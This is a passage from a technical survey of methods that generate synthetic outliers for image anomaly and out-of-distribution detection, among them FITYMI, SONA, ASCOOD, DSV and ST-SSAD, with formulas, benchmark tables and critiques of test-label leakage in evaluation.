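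Methods that choose augmentations automatically for other tasks don't transfer easily to outlier detection. AutoAugment, which was designed to improve classifiers, was among the worst sources of outliers in UNODE, at 62.3% on MVTec AD. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes a similar problem for graphs, which are networks of linked items. Several methods choose graph augmentations automatically, but they serve other tasks, and it is unclear how to use them without labeled outliers.

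*DuoAD* (2026) automatically selects which rotations and other geometric changes produce further normal examples, a choice Khan and Krawczyk make by hand. It keeps a transformation if applying it leaves a pretrained network's summary of the image largely unchanged. It needs no labels and is designed to work even when some of the images contain defects. The transformations it rejects could in principle be used to make outliers, but *DuoAD* doesn't use them that way.

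*AnomalyAgent* (Su, 2026) replaces the fixed pool with an AI agent that designs each defect. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to generate a defect, criticise the result, look up relevant knowledge and try again. A simple network trained on the agent's images reached an average precision of 99.3% on MVTec AD. But the agent's training starts from images of real defects, so it can't replace AutoAugOOD for a user who has no images of outliers.

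## The case for generating outliers close to the normal data

The eight transformations in AutoAugOOD's pool can rotate a cat, blur it or move a piece of it, but none can turn it into a fox. The resulting image often carries a sign of the edit, such as a seam. Supporters of generated outliers argue that a network may learn to detect that sign instead of learning what cats look like. They prefer to train on images that keep the background and style of the normal data and change only the features that identify the animal as a cat.

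Foxes are a real difficulty for detectors. Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, took each CIFAR-10 class as normal and looked for the class in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, that each detector handled worst. CSI averaged 76.1% on its hardest classes, compared with 94.3% on the usual test. With cats as the normal class, its hardest class was foxes, at 65.0%. (The lead author also led the work on UNODE, but the two papers spell the surname differently.)

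### FITYMI: stopping a generator early

Mirzae and colleagues get their outliers from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. A fully trained one would produce normal images, so they stop the training before it gets that far. The method, usually abbreviated to FITYMI, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model from scratch on the normal images.
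2. Stop when its images are close to the normal ones but still visibly wrong. The measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The rule of thumb is to stop at five times the FID that the model would eventually reach. For one CIFAR-10 class that is about 40, since a fully trained model gets to about 8.
3. Generate a set of outliers, and train a pretrained image network to tell them from the normal images.
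4. Store the network's features for the normal images, and score a new image by its distance from the nearest ones.

If $y$ is a normal image $x$ with an amount of noise $t$ added, the diffusion model $s_\theta$ learns which way to change $y$ to make it more probable:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\, \big\| \nabla_{y} \log p_t(y \mid x) - s_\theta(y, t) \big\|^2\Big],$$

where $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the density of noisy versions of $x$ and $\lambda(t)$ balances the different noise levels. The detector's loss is the binary one used for CutPaste, with generated images in place of altered ones.

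The argument for early stopping is that a diffusion model's training loss puts an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distribution and the normal data. The generated images should therefore approach the normal ones steadily during training, whereas those of a generative adversarial network fluctuate in quality. But the divergence describes the whole set of images, so it can be small even when some of them are far from normal. If 90% of a generator's images matched the normal data perfectly and 10% were nothing like it, the divergence would be only about 0.11.

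The table shows how the stopping point affected the AUROC. The last row is the same pretrained network without any training on generated images.

| FID when training stopped | CIFAR-10 | Hardest CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | 96.8 | 82.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7 | 87.1 |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| Below 20 | 92.6 | 68.2 |
| No generated outliers | 91.0 | 65.5 |

Moving the outliers closer to the normal data helps a good deal, up to a point. Once the generator gets too good at imitating normal data, almost all of the benefit disappears, because many of the images it produces as outliers are ordinary pictures of the normal class. In the previous section's Gaussian analysis, the best distance was also intermediate.

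At the best stopping point, FITYMI scores 90.0% on the hardest classes, compared with 82.3% for the best earlier method. Each detector is tested on its own worst class, so the outliers differ between detectors. When Mirzae and colleagues instead used a separate classifier to pick one similar class for all the detectors, FITYMI scored 92.8% and the next best 85.4%, so its lead doesn't depend on testing each detector on its own worst class.

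The lead was smaller on four datasets whose classes are naturally similar. FITYMI scored 88.7% on aircraft models, 90.8% on car models, 91.2% on types of white blood cell and 97.0% on kinds of weather. Mirzae and colleagues describe this as an improvement of roughly eight points, but the margin over the best competing method on each dataset is between 2.7 and 4.7 points.

They also replaced the diffusion model with six other generators. On MVTec AD and the weather photographs, all six made the detector perform worse than it did without synthetic outliers. They suggest artefacts and a lack of variety as possible reasons, which would mean that bad generators have the same weakness as bad hand-made edits.

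### FITYMI's two scores on MVTec AD

Mirzaei and colleagues give two MVTec AD scores for FITYMI, 50.8% and 86.4%. The 86.4% is the original figure, and they report it in two tables. They don't explain the 50.8%, which looks like a mistake. Replacing it with 86.4% raises FITYMI's average over the ten datasets from 79.6% to 83.2%, still well below UNODE's 92.2%.

Even the correct figure is only about four points above the 82.5% that the pretrained network scored on MVTec AD without any generated images, and the full CutPaste method scored 95.2% from scratch. Generated images did worse still in UNODE's comparison of single augmentations. FITYMI's diffusion-model outliers, which are nearly correct pictures of the product, scored 63.1% on MVTec AD's factory defects, against 95.0% for CutPaste's crude, misplaced patches.

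The kind of shift FITYMI produces depends on the dataset. With CIFAR-10 classes, the partly trained generator makes creatures and vehicles that don't quite belong to the class, which is a semantic-level shift. With factory products, it makes damaged-looking versions of the same object. The user can't choose which kind to generate.

### SONA: changing the object and keeping the background

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced SONA to give more control over what changes. SONA adds noise to a normal photograph, then uses Stable Diffusion, a ready-made text-to-image generator, to remove the noise while steering the picture towards a different label. With a photograph of a barn and the new label "airliner", for example, the method is meant to replace the barn with something like an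 aircraft and keep the surroundings.

To find the barn, SONA compares the noise that the generator predicts with and without the label. Write $z_t$ for the noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ for the predicted noise and $c$ for a label. The difference is

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t).$$

Where $\psi$ is large, the label matters to the picture, and SONA marks those places with a mask $M_S$. Where it is smallest, the label hardly matters, and a second mask $M_N$ marks what Yoon and colleagues call nuisance, such as background. At each step the generator then uses the noise estimate $\epsilon(z_t) + s\Delta$, where $s$ is the strength of the steering and

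$$\Delta = -M_S(c_{\text{old}})\,\psi(c_{\text{old}}) + M_N(c_{\text{old}})\,\psi(c_{\text{old}}) + M_S(c_{\text{new}})\,\big(1 - M_N(c_{\text{old}})\big)\,\psi(c_{\text{new}}).$$

The first term removes the barn, the second preserves the background, and the third adds the airliner except where that would change the background. SONA randomizes the amount of starting noise for each photograph, so some outliers stay much closer to their source than others.

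The detector is a classifier that also has to sort the normal images into their classes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(\tilde{x}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(x, \tilde{x}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss on a normal image $x$ with label $y$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier-exposure term, which encourages an undecided prediction on the outlier $\tilde{x}$. (The published formula omits a logarithm, without which this term would be constant and have no effect on training.) $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ reduces the information shared by the features of a photograph and its altered version, which should discourage the classifier from relying on the background common to both.

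Yoon and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as normal data and the names of the other 800 as new labels. Their near outliers come from two collections of classes that resemble ImageNet classes but are not in ImageNet. Their far outliers are textures, plants and animals, and miscellaneous objects. The table shows SONA without its third loss term because the other methods don't have it.

| Training outliers | Near | Far |
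|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| CutPaste | 77.9 | 88.2 |
| FITYMI | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| AutoAugOOD | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| SONA | 87.2 | 94.5 |

The first three synthetic methods all made detection of near outliers worse than training with no outliers. This is not very surprising for CutPaste, which was meant for defects, but FITYMI was designed for this kind of test. FITYMI may not suit a setting with 200 classes, and Yoon and colleagues give few details of how they adapted it. With the third loss term, SONA reached 88.4% on near outliers and 95.9% on far ones.

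It even outperformed outlier exposure with real photographs of the 800 other classes, which scored 84.8% on near outliers. Those photographs differ from the normal ones in both object and background, so a classifier can distinguish them without using fine details of the object.

SONA's ablation gives more direct support for keeping the background. When the same steering was applied everywhere in the image, detection of near outliers was 82.9%, hardly better than with no synthetic outliers. Removing the old object and adding the new one outside the protected background raised it to 84.6%. Actively preserving the background as well raised it to 88.4%, the largest single gain.

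The results on birds are less clear, because SONA was designed for subtle differences but helped more with obvious ones. Yoon and colleagues used NABirds, a collection of 555 kinds of North American bird, training on some species and holding out others. On the held-out species, SONA scored between 77.5% and 79.3% in three versions of the test, about three points above the best of three simple detectors. On unrelated objects such as cars, it scored almost 99%, a gain of five to eight points.

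SONA's outliers are designed to be semantic-level shifts. Preserving the background should also teach the detector to ignore harmless changes, but it did so only slightly. When Yoon and colleagues counted corrupted photographs and artistic renderings of the 200 classes as normal, SONA's score on near outliers fell from 88.4% to 58.2%, which was still the highest of the nine methods compared.

### ASCOOD: using the classifier to damage its own evidence

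*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) presents ASCOOD, a method that makes outliers without a generator by finding the pixels the classifier relies on and damaging them.

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) treats an image as a combination of features that define its class and an environment that doesn't. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the environment. A spurious outlier has a familiar environment and an unfamiliar subject, so a classifier that relies on the environment will accept it as normal. A fine-grained outlier has a subject, such as a hen, that closely resembles the normal ones.

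For an image $x$ of class $c$, let $z_c$ be the classifier's raw output for that class. ASCOOD computes how each pixel affects it,

$$G = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x},$$

sets all but the largest values of $G$ to zero, and adds a multiple of what is left to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}} .$$

Suppose one pixel on a bird has brightness 0.2 and gradient 0.6, another has brightness 0.8 and gradient −0.5, and a pixel of water has brightness 0.5 and gradient 0.02. With $\alpha = 1$, the bird's dark pixel brightens to 0.8 and its bright pixel darkens to 0.3, while the water pixel barely changes.

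Adding the gradient raises the classifier's output for the bird's own class (in the example by about 0.61, if the output changes in proportion to the pixels). With a large enough $\alpha$, this destroys the bird's features but makes the classifier more confident, a mistake that training can then correct. Subtracting the gradient does similar damage but makes the classifier less confident, which leaves less for training to correct.

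The loss combines ordinary classification with a penalty for confidence on the damaged image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, U\big),$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, $U$ gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Before computing $p$, the network rescales each image's features $h$ to $\sigma(h - \mu_h)/\sigma_h$, where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's features and $\sigma$ is a constant. All feature vectors then have the same length, so the network can't become overconfident just by making them longer.

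The table gives AUROC for three kinds of test. Unlike ASCOOD, outlier exposure trained on a separate collection of real images. "Best rival" is the highest score among the 30 or so other methods Regmi compared.

| Normal data | Outliers | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Best rival | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Fine-grained | 80.5 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Cars | Fine-grained | 87.1 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
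| Waterbirds | Spurious | 77.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | Spurious | 82.5 | 70.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 78.5 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 91.1 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 98.3 |

ASCOOD's clearest gain is on Waterbirds. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, its false-alarm rate was 11.4%, compared with 31.7% for the next best method. Training on images with damaged birds and intact scenery should reduce false alarms, because it teaches the model not to make confident predictions from scenery alone. On the faces, ASCOOD's lead is about as large as the variation between training runs.

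Rotation prediction, one of the methods compared with ASCOOD, came close to it on CIFAR-10, with 96.4%, but scored only 82.0% on aircraft. This is consistent with its earlier difficulty with dog breeds, since different aircraft models, like different breeds, share the same upright orientation.

Regmi compared three edits on images of aircraft and cars. Adding the gradient gave 89.8% on aircraft and 91.9% on cars. Subtracting it gave 83.6% and 86.3%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 83.9% and 85.4%. On cars, subtracting and shuffling both did worse than the plain classifier. All three edits damage the features that matter, so damage alone doesn't explain why adding the gradient did better. Much of the advantage seems to come from the classifier's mistaken confidence.

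This doesn't clearly apply to the other tests. A comparison of ways to rescale the features on CIFAR-100 used outliers made by shuffling, and its score with the standard rescaling exactly matches ASCOOD's main CIFAR-100 score. Added gradients may therefore have contributed nothing to that main result.

### Editing pixels to change meaning

ASCOOD is hard to classify as either a pixel-level or a semantic-level shift. It changes brightness in a few places and leaves the object where it was, much as a scratch does, which makes it a pixel-level shift under the definition Mirzaei and colleagues use. But ASCOOD chooses those pixels because they determine the class, and Regmi regards the result as an image that has lost its class.

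A person might still see a bird with strange plumage in an image that ASCOOD has altered, because the pixels that matter to a classifier aren't always the ones that matter to people. Early in training, the pixels the classifier relies on may not be on the bird. Whether ASCOOD changes the meaning of an image therefore depends on how well the classifier has already learned the class.

This makes the division between pixel-level and semantic-level shifts less useful for sorting augmentations. Editing pixels can train a detector to find semantic-level outliers, as the tests on aircraft and cars show. Similarly, rotated cats helped CSI reject ships, even though the rotated cats did not belong to a new class. The division works better for describing test outliers. An unfamiliar aircraft model is a new class however the training images were made, and finding scratches in a factory is a different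 task. Regmi reports no tests on manufacturing defects, so it is unknown whether ASCOOD would help there.

### Computation and borrowed knowledge

FITYMI needs a new diffusion model for each set of normal images. The one-class CIFAR-10 test needs ten models, and MVTec AD would need fifteen, including one trained on 60 photographs of toothbrushes. The stopping rule adds more work because it requires training a model fully to find its FID.

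SONA uses an already trained generator. Yoon and colleagues made 200,000 outliers in about 8.1 hours, and training the classifier took five hours instead of four. The generator isn't used after training, so it doesn't slow down the detector. ASCOOD needs no generator, but during training it has to compute gradients for the pixels and run the classifier on a second set of images.

SONA is fast, but it relies on what Stable Diffusion has already learned. Yoon and colleagues' claim that their method needs no additional datasets holds only if one leaves out the huge collection of captioned images used to train the generator. The choice of new labels matters little, since captions from a general web collection gave 87.3% on near outliers, about one point less than the names of ImageNet classes. But all their tests use kinds of photographs that are well represented in Stable Diffusion's training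 data, and Regmi objects that foundation models may be of limited use for highly novel data. A generator trained on few images of circuit boards or tissue samples is unlikely to have learned which parts of them define their class.

ASCOOD also relies on some outside data. It makes its outliers from the training images alone, but its classifiers for Waterbirds, faces, aircraft and cars were pretrained on ImageNet. It also needs at least two labelled normal classes. With only one, the classifier would give that class a probability of 100% for every image, so penalising its confidence would have no effect. This rules out MVTec AD in its usual form, where each detector learns a single product.

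### Normal images labelled as outliers

The closer the outliers are to the normal data, the more of them will be normal by accident. All three methods have this risk. A FITYMI generator that trains for too long reproduces the normal class. SONA can start with so little noise that the original object remains. Regmi acknowledges that early in training, before the classifier can identify what to damage, ASCOOD's altered image may be no different from the original.

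The harm depends on which normal images get the wrong label. Suppose a fifth of the synthetic outliers are really normal dogs, sampled fairly from the normal data. The best binary classifier then gives an ordinary dog a probability of about 0.17 of being an outlier, instead of 0. Every dog's score rises by the same amount, so the classifier can still score foxes above dogs. Now suppose all the mislabeled dogs are brown, and brown dogs make up a tenth of the normal data. The probability for brown dogs is then 0.67. The classifier learns to flag them, and any threshold high enough to accept them will also let real outliers through.

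The two terms of ASCOOD's loss work against each other. If $x'$ is identical to $x$, the first term is smallest when the network is fully confident in the correct class, and the second when it gives every class the same probability. With two classes and $\lambda = 1$, the total is smallest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 78%. Regmi keeps the second term from dominating by setting $\lambda$ appropriately and fixing the length of the features.

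It is hard to tell from test scores how many of these mistakes a method makes. Yoon and colleagues offered SONA's images as a new test set, on which four existing detectors scored only 66% to 72%, compared with 77% to 87% on the two standard collections of near outliers. They take this as evidence that the images are challenging. The low scores could also mean that some of the images still show the original class, in which case a detector is right to accept them. Unlike COBRA, none of the three algorithms checks its outliers one by one, so the scores can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by having people label a few hundred of the images.

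## The case that synthetic outliers help only when they resemble the real ones

Pasted patches work well for detecting factory defects, and rotation works well for detecting unfamiliar animals and vehicles. Supporters attribute these results to what each augmentation teaches the network about continuity or shape. Critics offer the simpler explanation that factory defects look a little like pasted patches, so training on patches exposes the detector to examples close to those in the test.

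Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, make the fullest case that synthetic outliers help only when they resemble the real ones, a resemblance they call "alignment". They claim that the better-aligned of two augmentations gives the better detector, and that a badly aligned one gives a worse detector than training with no synthetic outliers. If they are right, a user without examples of real outliers can't check the most important setting, the choice of augmentation. *No Shifted Augmentations* (2023) raises the same concern, noting that methods based on hard augmentations assume the altered images are a good proxy for true outliers.

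### Outliers from a known source

Yoo and colleagues tested 13 augmentations with three detectors:

- A denoising autoencoder receives an altered image and learns to output the original. A new image's score is the squared difference between the image and the network's output. The version without augmentation is an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to copy normal images.
- DeepSAD pulls the representations of normal images towards a centre $c$ and pushes altered images away from it, using the loss $\|f(x) - c\| + 1/\|f(A(x)) - c\|$. Without augmentation only the first term remains, which gives Deep SVDD.
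- An augmentation predictor works like Golan and El-Yaniv's network, which guesses the transformation applied to an image. It has no version without augmentation.

Yoo and colleagues ran these detectors on 420 tasks. In 360, one class from a standard image collection was normal and another supplied the outliers. In the other 60, they made the outliers by applying a known function (Cutout, an upside-down flip or a colour inversion) to normal images. They could then train a detector on the same function that made the test outliers or on a different one.

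The table gives AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10 images. GEOM is a mixture of rotations, flips and shifts.

| Detector | Trained on | Cutout outliers | Flipped | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | Cutout | 97.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| | Flip | 77.1 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| | Inversion | 74.6 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 69.0 |
| | GEOM | 81.3 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 62.1 |
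| DeepSAD | Cutout | 99.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| | Flip | 72.7 | 87.6 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| | Inversion | 67.4 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 69.5 |
| | GEOM | 93.8 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Augmentation predictor | Cutout | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| | Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| | Inversion | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| | GEOM | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

The matching augmentation scores highest for every detector and every known function. A denoising autoencoder trained on Cutout scores 97.4% on Cutout outliers but 59.3% on flipped images.

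The autoencoder's output images suggest why a match works so well. An ordinary autoencoder copies a picture with a black patch almost as accurately as one without, so the two get similar scores. An autoencoder trained on Cutout fills in the patch, which makes the output differ from the input and raises the score. In one example, this training improved the AUROC from 86.5% to 98.6%. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the outlier, training on rotation taught the autoencoder to turn the 9s back into 6s, and the AUROC rose from 54.9% to 90.3%.

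### Whether a poor match does harm

Yoo and colleagues tested the second half of their claim by comparing the denoising autoencoder and DeepSAD with their versions without augmentation, using a paired Wilcoxon test on 20 tasks per comparison. The test ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. They counted an augmentation as helpful if the one-sided p-value was below 0.05, and as harmful if it was above 0.95.

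They also sorted the augmentations into five families: local, geometric, colour, pixel-by-pixel and mixed. Two detectors, three kinds of artificial outlier and 13 augmentations make 78 comparisons. The counts below group the p-values from these comparisons by whether the augmentation came from the same family as the test outliers.

| | Helped | No clear effect | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 17 | 1 | 0 |
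| Different family | 17 | 22 | 21 |

Augmentations that match the real outliers almost always improve detection. About a third of the mismatched ones made detection worse than using no augmentation, and somewhat fewer improved it. With 60 mismatched comparisons, chance alone would produce about three false gains and three false losses, so most of the gains and losses are probably real.

The harm also depends on the detector and the outliers. Nine of the ten mismatched augmentations made the denoising autoencoder worse at finding Cutout patches, and none made it better. No augmentation made it worse at finding flipped images or inverted colours. DeepSAD got better at finding inverted colours after training on rotations or flips, although neither changes any colours. The claim that synthetic outliers help only when they resemble the real ones is therefore too strong as a general rule, even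 in experiments designed to measure alignment directly.

### The size of the alteration

Alignment also depends on how strongly an augmentation changes the image, so even the right kind of alteration can hurt detection if it is far too large. Yoo and colleagues trained denoising autoencoders on Cutout patches of nine fixed widths and tested them on Cutout outliers of varying size. Compared with no augmentation, patches up to 40% of the image's width improved detection, patches of 50% made no clear difference, and patches of 60% or more made it worse.

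They report that the test patches averaged about 19% of the image's width, which would make training patches of 20% the best match. But they also report that detection improved as the training patches got smaller, whereas a strict alignment account would predict a peak near the true size. The true size is uncertain. They say they used PyTorch's default settings where these existed, and PyTorch's default range for this augmentation, 0.02 to 0.33, refers to area. If they used PyTorch's version, the test patches averaged about 40% of the image's width, and training patches much smaller than the real ones still worked well.

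### Better on birds, worse on trucks

An augmentation can improve a detector's average score and still make it worse at finding some outliers. Yoo and colleagues trained DeepSAD with airplanes as the normal class and rotated airplanes as synthetic outliers. DeepSAD was better than Deep SVDD at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily. The denoising autoencoder showed a similar but smaller effect.

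One proposed explanation is that photographs of cars and trucks usually include the ground, which already distinguishes them from airplanes. Rotated airplanes still have sky around them, so training on them shifts the detector's attention to outliers with sky, such as birds. This is plausible for birds but doesn't explain the improvement on frogs and deer.

The idea that outliers in training can bias a detector comes from Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They picked one class as normal, added real rather than synthetic examples of a single abnormal class to the training data, and tested the detector separately on each of the other classes. They measured recall, the share of outliers caught, at a fixed rate of false alarms.

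When tops from a clothing dataset were the normal class and shirts were the training outliers, recall rose for similar garments such as pullovers but stayed the same or fell sharply for dissimilar items such as boots. In a dataset of radio signals, recall on two kinds of misuse rose from almost zero to over 93%, while recall on two others dropped by more than 50%.

The losses were much smaller when the training outliers looked unlike the normal class. Training on sneakers raised recall to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, but recall changed little for the other classes. Mixing shirts and sneakers helped with most classes but made trousers harder to detect. Ye and colleagues think outliers close to the normal data change the scoring function more, and unevenly.

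They call the change in recall the relative scoring bias. If scores follow Gaussian distributions, a detector's recall on one class of outlier is

$$R = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_0 - z\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal scores, $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are those for the class of outlier, and $z$ depends on the false-alarm rate (about 1.645 for 5%). The bias is $R$ for the detector trained with outliers minus $R$ for the one trained without them. Suppose normal scores have mean 0, all standard deviations are 1, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If boots have a mean score of 3, the detector catches 91% of them. If training on shirts lowers that mean to 1.5 and doesn't change the normal scores, the detector catches 44%, a bias of −47 percentage points.

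This is a reason for caution when generating outliers close to the normal data, as FITYMI and SONA do. It does not rule out the approach, since Ye and colleagues trained on outliers from one or two classes, and SONA's more varied images improved detection of far outliers as well as near ones.

### Choosing augmentations with the test labels

If a detector's performance depends on how closely the synthetic outliers resemble the real ones, a researcher can get a high score by trying several augmentations on the test set and reporting the best. That requires labels identifying the outliers in the test set, which a user with a new dataset doesn't have. Yoo and colleagues accuse the field of cherry-picking in this way and creating an "illusion" of success.

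The problem exists even if all the augmentations are equally good. Suppose ten of them have a true AUROC of 80% and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 83% on average. Real differences between augmentations make the possible gain much larger.

Yoo and colleagues support the charge by citing studies that choose different outliers for different test data. A 2022 detector by Ding, Pang and Shen used CutMix, the augmentation that performed best in their own experiment, to make outliers for most datasets. For three medical datasets, it used real outliers from another medical dataset instead. Studies of outlier exposure have taken outliers from one huge image collection when testing on CIFAR-10 and from a different one when testing on ImageNet.

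These examples show that researchers adapt their outliers to the test, but not that they always used test labels to do it. Some use of prior knowledge is legitimate. A bottle manufacturer who knows that cracks are local can choose CutPaste over rotation without seeing a cracked bottle. Choosing the patch size by its test score is harder to justify, because the manufacturer couldn't do the same.

*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* examined ten detectors of abnormal nodes in graphs and found that many studies used test labels to choose their settings. For one detector, researchers had set the weight between two losses separately for each dataset. Across the settings tried, the gap between the best and worst AUROC averaged from 7.3% to 30.0% of the best, depending on the detector.

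In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) audited the code of detectors that look for whole abnormal graphs, such as unusual molecules. A shared benchmark, UB-GOLD, kept whichever checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) had the highest test AUROC. Of 14 other code bases, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. On nine datasets, choosing the checkpoint by test AUROC raised the average score of 12 detectors by 5.12 points compared with using the final checkpoint. About half of the gain was associated with choosing the checkpoint and reporting the score on the same graphs. The top two detectors kept their lead under every checkpoint rule, but the order below them changed.

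These figures don't automatically apply to images. Lu and Yan list precautions that image researchers have taken: EfficientAD reports the score of the final model, ADer fixes the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance, and MVTec AD 2 keeps its test labels on an evaluation server. *DAVIS* (2026), which detects outliers from the activations of an image classifier, tunes its settings without a validation set of outliers. Such precautions prevent inflated scores, but they don't show a user which augmentation to choose.

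### DSV: choosing between trained models

Yoo and Akoglu, who made the charge of cherry-picking, have also worked on two remedies. In one, *DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the user trains a detector for each candidate setting, and DSV picks one of them by estimating alignment. DSV assumes access to the test images, including the outliers, but not to their labels.

Ideally, DSV would measure the distance between synthetic and real outliers in each detector's features. It can't, because it doesn't know which test images are outliers, so it splits the problem into two quantities. For one normal image $n$, one synthetic outlier $a$ and one real outlier $o$, these are

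$$h_d = \frac{\|o - n\| + \|o - a\|}{\|a - n\|} - 1, \qquad h_s = \frac{(o-n)^\top (a-n)}{\|a-n\|^2} .$$

The discordance $h_d$ is zero if the real outlier lies on the line segment between the normal image and the synthetic outlier, and grows as it moves away from that segment. The separability $h_s$ measures how far along the line the real outlier lies, from 0 at the normal image to 1 at the synthetic outlier. With $n = (0,0)$, $a = (10,0)$ and $o = (8,6)$, the discordance is about 0.63 and the separability is 0.8. A perfect match has a discordance of 0 and a separability of 1.

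DSV estimates both quantities from the unlabelled test set as a whole. Let $\gamma$ be the share of outliers in it. If each group of images is tightly bunched, the estimates are approximately

$$L_{\text{dis}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2} h_d, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} \approx \sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\; h_s .$$

DSV chooses the detector with the lowest value of $L_{\text{dis}} - \min(L_{\text{sep}}, \tfrac{1}{2})/L_{\text{dis}}$. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying explanation, that a higher $L_{\text{sep}}$ is better up to 1/2, requires a minimum.)

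Yoo and colleagues tested DSV on the 15 categories of MVTec AD and six kinds of metal part, with 17 patch sizes for each augmentation. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Filling of the patch | Average over 17 sizes | New random size each time | Size chosen by DSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (Cutout) | 73.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Average colour of the patch | 73.9 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Black with soft edges | 74.3 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
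| Material from elsewhere (CutPaste) | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.4 |

DSV improves on the average size by about 7 to 10 points and significantly outperforms all eight alternatives that Yoo and colleagues tested. Its advantage over varying the size at random is smaller for CutPaste and Cutout, and it does slightly worse than random variation for the average-colour patch. Random variation also takes much less computation, because it needs only one detector instead of the 17 that DSV needs.

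Patch size also complicates the earlier comparison between CutPaste and Cutout. On carpet, Cutout's AUROC ranged from 24.2% to 81.5%, and was highest with patches covering about 0.13% of the image. Li and colleagues had reported 35.3%. Their experiment on fillings still supports real material over grey rectangles, but Cutout seems to have performed poorly partly because its patches were too large.

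### ST-SSAD: tuning the augmentation during training

*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) introduces ST-SSAD, a method that adjusts the augmentation's settings while the detector trains, which avoids training a separate detector for every setting. The augmentation's output must change smoothly with its settings so that the network can compute which way to adjust them.

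For local defects they use CutDiff, which subtracts a soft-edged dark blob from the image. Its size, shape and angle are all adjustable. For semantic-level outliers they use rotation by an adjustable angle. ST-SSAD alternates between two steps:

1. Train the detector to tell normal images from altered ones, using the current settings.
2. Compute the features of the normal images, the altered images and an unlabelled set that contains real outliers. Then adjust the settings to reduce the distance between the unlabelled images and the other two groups.

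With the features rescaled to a common spread, the quantity to reduce in the second step is

$$L_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{2|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \big( \|z - \mu_{\text{normal}}\| + \|z - \mu_{\text{altered}}\| \big),$$

where $Z$ holds the features of the unlabelled images and the two $\mu$ are the average features of the normal and altered images. If the synthetic outliers match the real ones, every unlabelled image is close to one average or the other. The calculation also takes into account that changing the augmentation changes the detector. Yoo and colleagues start from four different settings and keep the result whose outlier scores vary most over the unlabelled set.

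When Yoo and colleagues damaged carpet images with CutDiff patches of 25 different sizes and shapes, ST-SSAD learned roughly the right size and shape each time.

On 18 pairs of house-number digits, ST-SSAD averaged 80.6% and was the best method on 16 pairs. A detector that picked a new random angle in each round of training averaged 71.4%. With 6s as normal and 9s as outliers, ST-SSAD learned to rotate by 180° and scored 94.4%.

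The gains on real defects were smaller. Yoo and colleagues tested 23 types of defect from four MVTec AD categories, one type at a time. ST-SSAD averaged 72.2%, against 68.5% for CutDiff with random settings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). ST-SSAD was the best method on nine of the 23 types.

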